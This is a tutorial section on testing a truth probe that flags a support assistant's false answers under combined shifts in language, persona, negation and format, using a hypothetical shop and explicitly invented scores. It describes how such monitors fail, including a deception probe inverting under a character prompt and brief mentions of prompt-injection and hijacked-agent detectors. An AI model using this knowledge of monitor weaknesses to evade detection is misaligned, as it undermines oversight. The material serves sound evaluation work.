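A tester can use that ranking to decide which axis to test first, but several axes usually change at once when a probe is in use. This section works through a hypothetical example with invented scores, from listing the possible tests to deciding what the results let the tester claim.

### The case and its cost

A travel gear shop runs a support assistant in English and French, and its staff can give the assistant a persona. The shop wants to flag false answers regardless of their cause, so it labels statements by whether they are factually true. It has one probe, trained on affirmative English statements about which country a city is in.

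| Axis | Training value | Held-out values |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cities | Currencies; dialling codes |
| Format | Bare statement | Answer in a chat |
| Polarity | Affirmative | Negated |
| Language | English | French |
| Speaker | None | Max, a friendly expert; a seller who never contradicts a customer |

In every seller prompt, the customer has just suggested the wrong answer, so the seller persona favors the false reply. For bare statements, an opening sentence describes the persona and the suggestion. The true and false versions of each fact follow the same text, so a probe can't pass by detecting the prompt.

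The five axes give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. With 100 facts per topic, each in a true and a false version, every combination has 200 items and the full grid has 14,400. A smaller alternative is to test the familiar combination and then change one value at a time, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8 sets, or 1,600 items.

A script can write most of the 14,400 short texts, and running them through a model takes little compute, but checking them is slow. If a French speaker needs 30 seconds per item, the 7,200 French items in the full grid take 60 hours, compared with 1 hour and 40 minutes for a single French set. The full grid also produces more false positives. If the tester compares each of the other 71 sets with the familiar one at the 5% significance level, on average three or four will differ significantly even if there are no real differences.

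### How two passes can hide a failure

The cheap plan misses failures that appear only when two changes meet. Here are four of the invented AUROCs, all for bare statements about cities:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Seller | 0.90 | 0.66 |

This can happen without any special interaction between French and the seller. Suppose that in the familiar set, true statements score 3 points higher than false ones on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. French weakens the truth signal and narrows the gap by 1.2 points. The seller adds a cue that favors the false answer, which narrows the gap by another 1.2. Either change alone leaves a gap of 1.8, but together they leave only 0.6. The first 1.2-point loss lowers the AUROC only a little because the two groups are still far apart. The second lowers it about three times as much.

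The broadest evidence on combined shifts comes from image classification. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 100,000 models and found that accuracy usually fell further when shifts were combined. The exception was a broken correlation between the label and another feature, such as colour. This was the hardest single shift, and adding others to it made almost no difference. These results are averages over many methods, so they don't show how often a particular classifier passes two tests and fails their combination. They suggest running the eight sets that take little work first, because combining a change that already makes the probe fail with other changes will reveal little.

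For truth probes, the closest example is the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 31B. It passed three separate confounder tests but inverted under a shared character prompt. That prompt combines several cues that favor the false reply, but the combination may not have caused the failure, because von Klinski and colleagues suspect a further confound.

### Choosing which combinations to add

Software testers also have too many combinations to try. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that most software failures are caused by one or two factors, though many involve three or more. This supports pairwise testing, in which every pair of values from different factors appears in at least one test.

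*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures coverage as the share of valid value combinations that appear in a data set. The shop's grid has 57 pairs of values from different axes, and the eight sets with at most one new value each contain 38 of them. In the other 19, both values are new. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) defines a covering array as the smallest list of tests that contains every such combination. A covering array for all 57 pairs would need only nine sets.

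For 200 extra items, that looks like a bargain. But most of the nine sets change several axes at once, so a low score wouldn't identify the cause. Two changes can also cancel out. Take a probe that ignores truth and gives a high score to any answer naming the currency that the context suggests:

| Customer's suggestion | Polarity | Answer with the higher score | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Affirmative | Japan's currency is the yen. | yes |
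| None | Negated | Japan's currency is not the yen. | no |
| The euro | Affirmative | Japan's currency is the euro. | no |
| The euro | Negated | Japan's currency is not the euro. | yes |

This probe fails when either the polarity or the speaker changes, but passes when both do. The shop therefore keeps the eight single-change sets and adds combinations that are likely in use or that could add up to a failure:

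| Combination | How common in use | Reason to expect a larger loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and French | Every French conversation | Both may weaken the truth signal | Cross |
| Chat and seller | Whenever staff choose this persona | The chat template may strengthen the persona | Cross |
| French and seller | Whenever a French customer meets this persona | A weaker signal meets a cue for the false answer | Cross |
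| Chat and negation | Whenever the assistant corrects a customer | Questions can change what "yes" and "no" mean | Cross |
| French and negation | Fairly common | Models seem to share negation across languages | Combined sets only |
| New topic and any other change | Very common | New subject matter usually costs little | Combined sets only |
| Max and any other change | Common | Max adds no cue for the false answer | Leave out |

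A "yes" to a negative question is hard to label. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models moral questions in six languages. They read an opening "yes" as agreement with the judgment named in the question, then compared that reading with the full sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions but in 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The meaning of "yes" also varied with the model and the exact wording. Every chat answer in the shop's test is therefore a full sentence, because a bare "Yes" to "Doesn't Japan use the yen?" can't be labelled reliably.

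The evidence that models share a representation of negation across languages comes from Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*). They subtracted the activations for affirmative sentences from those for their negated versions, then added the resulting vector to a model's activations while it translated. In three of their six models, a vector from English sentences added a negation to at least 93% of French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. A fault with "not" in English may therefore recur with "ne … pas" in French. But the vector separates negated from affirmative sentences, whereas a probe's polarity problem concerns how truth combines with negation, so it is still worth testing directly whether the fault recurs.

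Testing pairs is not enough either, because the effects of a probe's cues can add up. In the earlier speaker example, each of three cues was harmless alone, but together they reversed the ranking. The shop therefore adds two sets, one affirmative and one negated, that each combine currencies, chat, French and the seller. Using both polarities guards against the cues cancelling each other out. The plan now has 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 sets and 2,800 items, 19% of the full grid, and covers 48 of the 57 pairs.

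### Training on an axis or keeping it as a test

The shop first runs the eight cheap sets as a pilot. Its probe passes all of them except negation, where the AUROC is 0.09. A reference probe reaches 0.96 on that set, so the shop retrains its own probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated English statements.

The training data now includes "not", so measuring transfer requires a form of negation that isn't in it. The shop holds out "other than", as in "Japan uses a currency other than the euro", and uses it for every negated set in the final test.

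Jayabahu's secret-bit experiments include a test of this kind. In the version where the model has to work out the bit, Jayabahu trained a probe on two of four question templates. From layer 28 onwards, the frozen probe reached 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two. All four templates require the same kind of comparison, so the result shows transfer to new wording but not to new kinds of inference.

The alternative is to hold out a whole axis. Von Klinski and colleagues trained on answers that break an instruction but not on characters, so their character tests still measured transfer. The shop does the same by keeping French and both personas out of training.

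If the shop later adds the seller's answers to the training data, it must also label them by whether they are true, not by whether they follow the persona. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on their dishonest-person set, where true statements count as lies, it scored only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

The choice depends on whether new values will appear in use. The shop serves no third language, so training on French and then testing on new French facts would answer its practical question. However, the shop could then no longer use French to test whether the probe handles a language outside its training data. Staff can invent new personas at any time, so at least one persona should always be held out of training.

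The pilot uses 100 facts per topic, and the plan also reserves another 100 per topic for the final test. If the tester retrains the probe because of the final results, the final test's facts become development data and the next test needs new ones. The pilot and the final test together use 4,400 items, including 1,200 in French that need 10 hours of checking.

### Rules fixed before the final run

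The tester writes down the pass and fail rules before scoring the final sets, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards to discount a disappointing result. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a fault detector raised alarms on 29 of 45 stretches of fault-free data, but presents this as a description and not a confirmed result because it had set no limit for this measure in advance.

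The shop adopts four rules:

1. **Ranking:** A set passes if the whole 95% interval for its AUROC is at or above 0.85 and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is unresolved.
2. **Fixed cutoff:** The probe may flag at most 10 of the 100 true answers and must catch at least 60 of the 100 false ones.
3. **Worst case:** Every set must pass separately. A good average can't rescue a failed set.
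4. **Inversion:** If the whole interval is below 0.5, the tester reports the score unchanged and doesn't flip its sign. The probe needs retraining before the shop uses it on any input that contains that change.

The "unresolved" category keeps a small test from being mistaken for a clear result. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses a similar category when it asks AI judges whether evidence points both ways. The paper required in advance that each judge recognise at least 70% of the conflicts it had reported. Two of the four judges recognised only 56% and 54%, so the paper excludes their results and leaves its question open for those models.

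The tester sets the cutoff to flag 5% of true answers in the familiar set, then freezes it along with the retrained probe. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a cutoff's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new data. Calibration transfer failed badly in *CyberCane* (2026), where phishing detectors with cutoffs set for a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate messages in a newer collection. Even a cutoff that allowed no false positives on the validation data wrongly flagged at least 8.9% of those messages.

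The second rule limits both kinds of error because a shift can increase either one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes two detectors for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions to try to take over a model. One detector missed many more attacks in code but raised few false alarms. The other still caught attacks in code but blocked too much harmless legal text, and a single combined score hid this difference.

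The cutoff must also be set using the same kind of score it is applied to. Cooney and colleagues traced the error in the deception probe they replicated to the released code, which set the cutoff from the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for one average score per reply. The shop sets and applies the cutoff using one score per answer, taken at the answer's last token.

The limit of 10 allows for chance, since a probe that flags 5% of true answers on average would exceed it in only about 1% of sets. The ranking limit follows from the other two numbers, because in the noise model above a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.86 to catch 60% of false answers while flagging 10% of true ones.

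Before accepting these limits, the shop should work out what they mean for its staff. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the share of alarms that are real when a proportion π of cases are positive:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR is the share of false answers caught, and FPR is the share of true answers flagged. If 2% of the assistant's answers are false, a probe that just meets the limits has a precision of 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098) = 0.11. About one alarm in nine would be real, which the shop accepts because staff can check a currency or a dialling code in seconds.

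### The results and the claim they permit

The final test uses the retrained probe and the reserved facts. Each row gives only the changes from the familiar set, and the intervals come from the standard-error formula in the section on building a test.

| Set | AUROC (95% interval) | True answers flagged, of 100 | False answers caught, of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 5 | 91 | Pass |
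| Currencies | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 7 | 88 | Pass |
| Dialling codes | 0.95 (0.92–0.98) | 24 | 95 | Fail at cutoff |
| Chat | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 5 | 90 | Pass |
| "Other than" | 0.94 (0.91–0.97) | 9 | 80 | Pass |
| French | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 7 | 64 | Pass |
| Max | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 6 | 87 | Pass |
| Seller | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 7 | 62 | Pass |
| Chat, French | 0.89 (0.84–0.94) | 8 | 63 | Unresolved |
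| Chat, seller | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 8 | 69 | Pass |
| French, seller | 0.66 (0.58–0.74) | 10 | 24 | Fail |
| Chat, "other than" | 0.93 (0.89–0.97) | 8 | 75 | Pass |
| Currencies, chat, French, seller | 0.63 (0.55–0.71) | 11 | 22 | Fail |
| Currencies, chat, French, seller, "other than" | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) | 10 | 32 | Fail |

The average AUROC is 0.88, above the limit, although three sets fail on ranking.

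On the dialling-code set, the probe ranks the answers well but scores them all lower, so the frozen cutoff flags almost a quarter of the true ones. A separate cutoff for dialling codes would probably fix this, and the shop would have to test it on new facts. Ordinary French chat needs more data. With 200 facts instead of 100, a score of 0.89 would pass the ranking rule.

Adding "other than" to the fully combined set raises the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.72. Partial cancellation could explain this, but no rule covered the comparison in advance, so the tester reports it only as an observation.

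The shop can start using the probe on English chats about cities, including those with the seller. It should leave the probe off in French until it has established whether the probe works on ordinary French chat and fixed the failure with the seller. English chats about currencies are a reasonable next step, since the probe passed on the new topic and the chat format separately, but the only test sets that combine them also change the language and the speaker. The test used only supplied answers, so the shop also needs to grade a sample of the assistant's own replies before relying on the alarms.

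The results support this claim: "On supplied English answers about cities, in chat format and at a fixed cutoff, the probe flagged at most 8% of true answers and caught at least 69% of false ones. This held both without a persona and with a seller persona that was absent from its training data. The probe failed on French answers with that persona."
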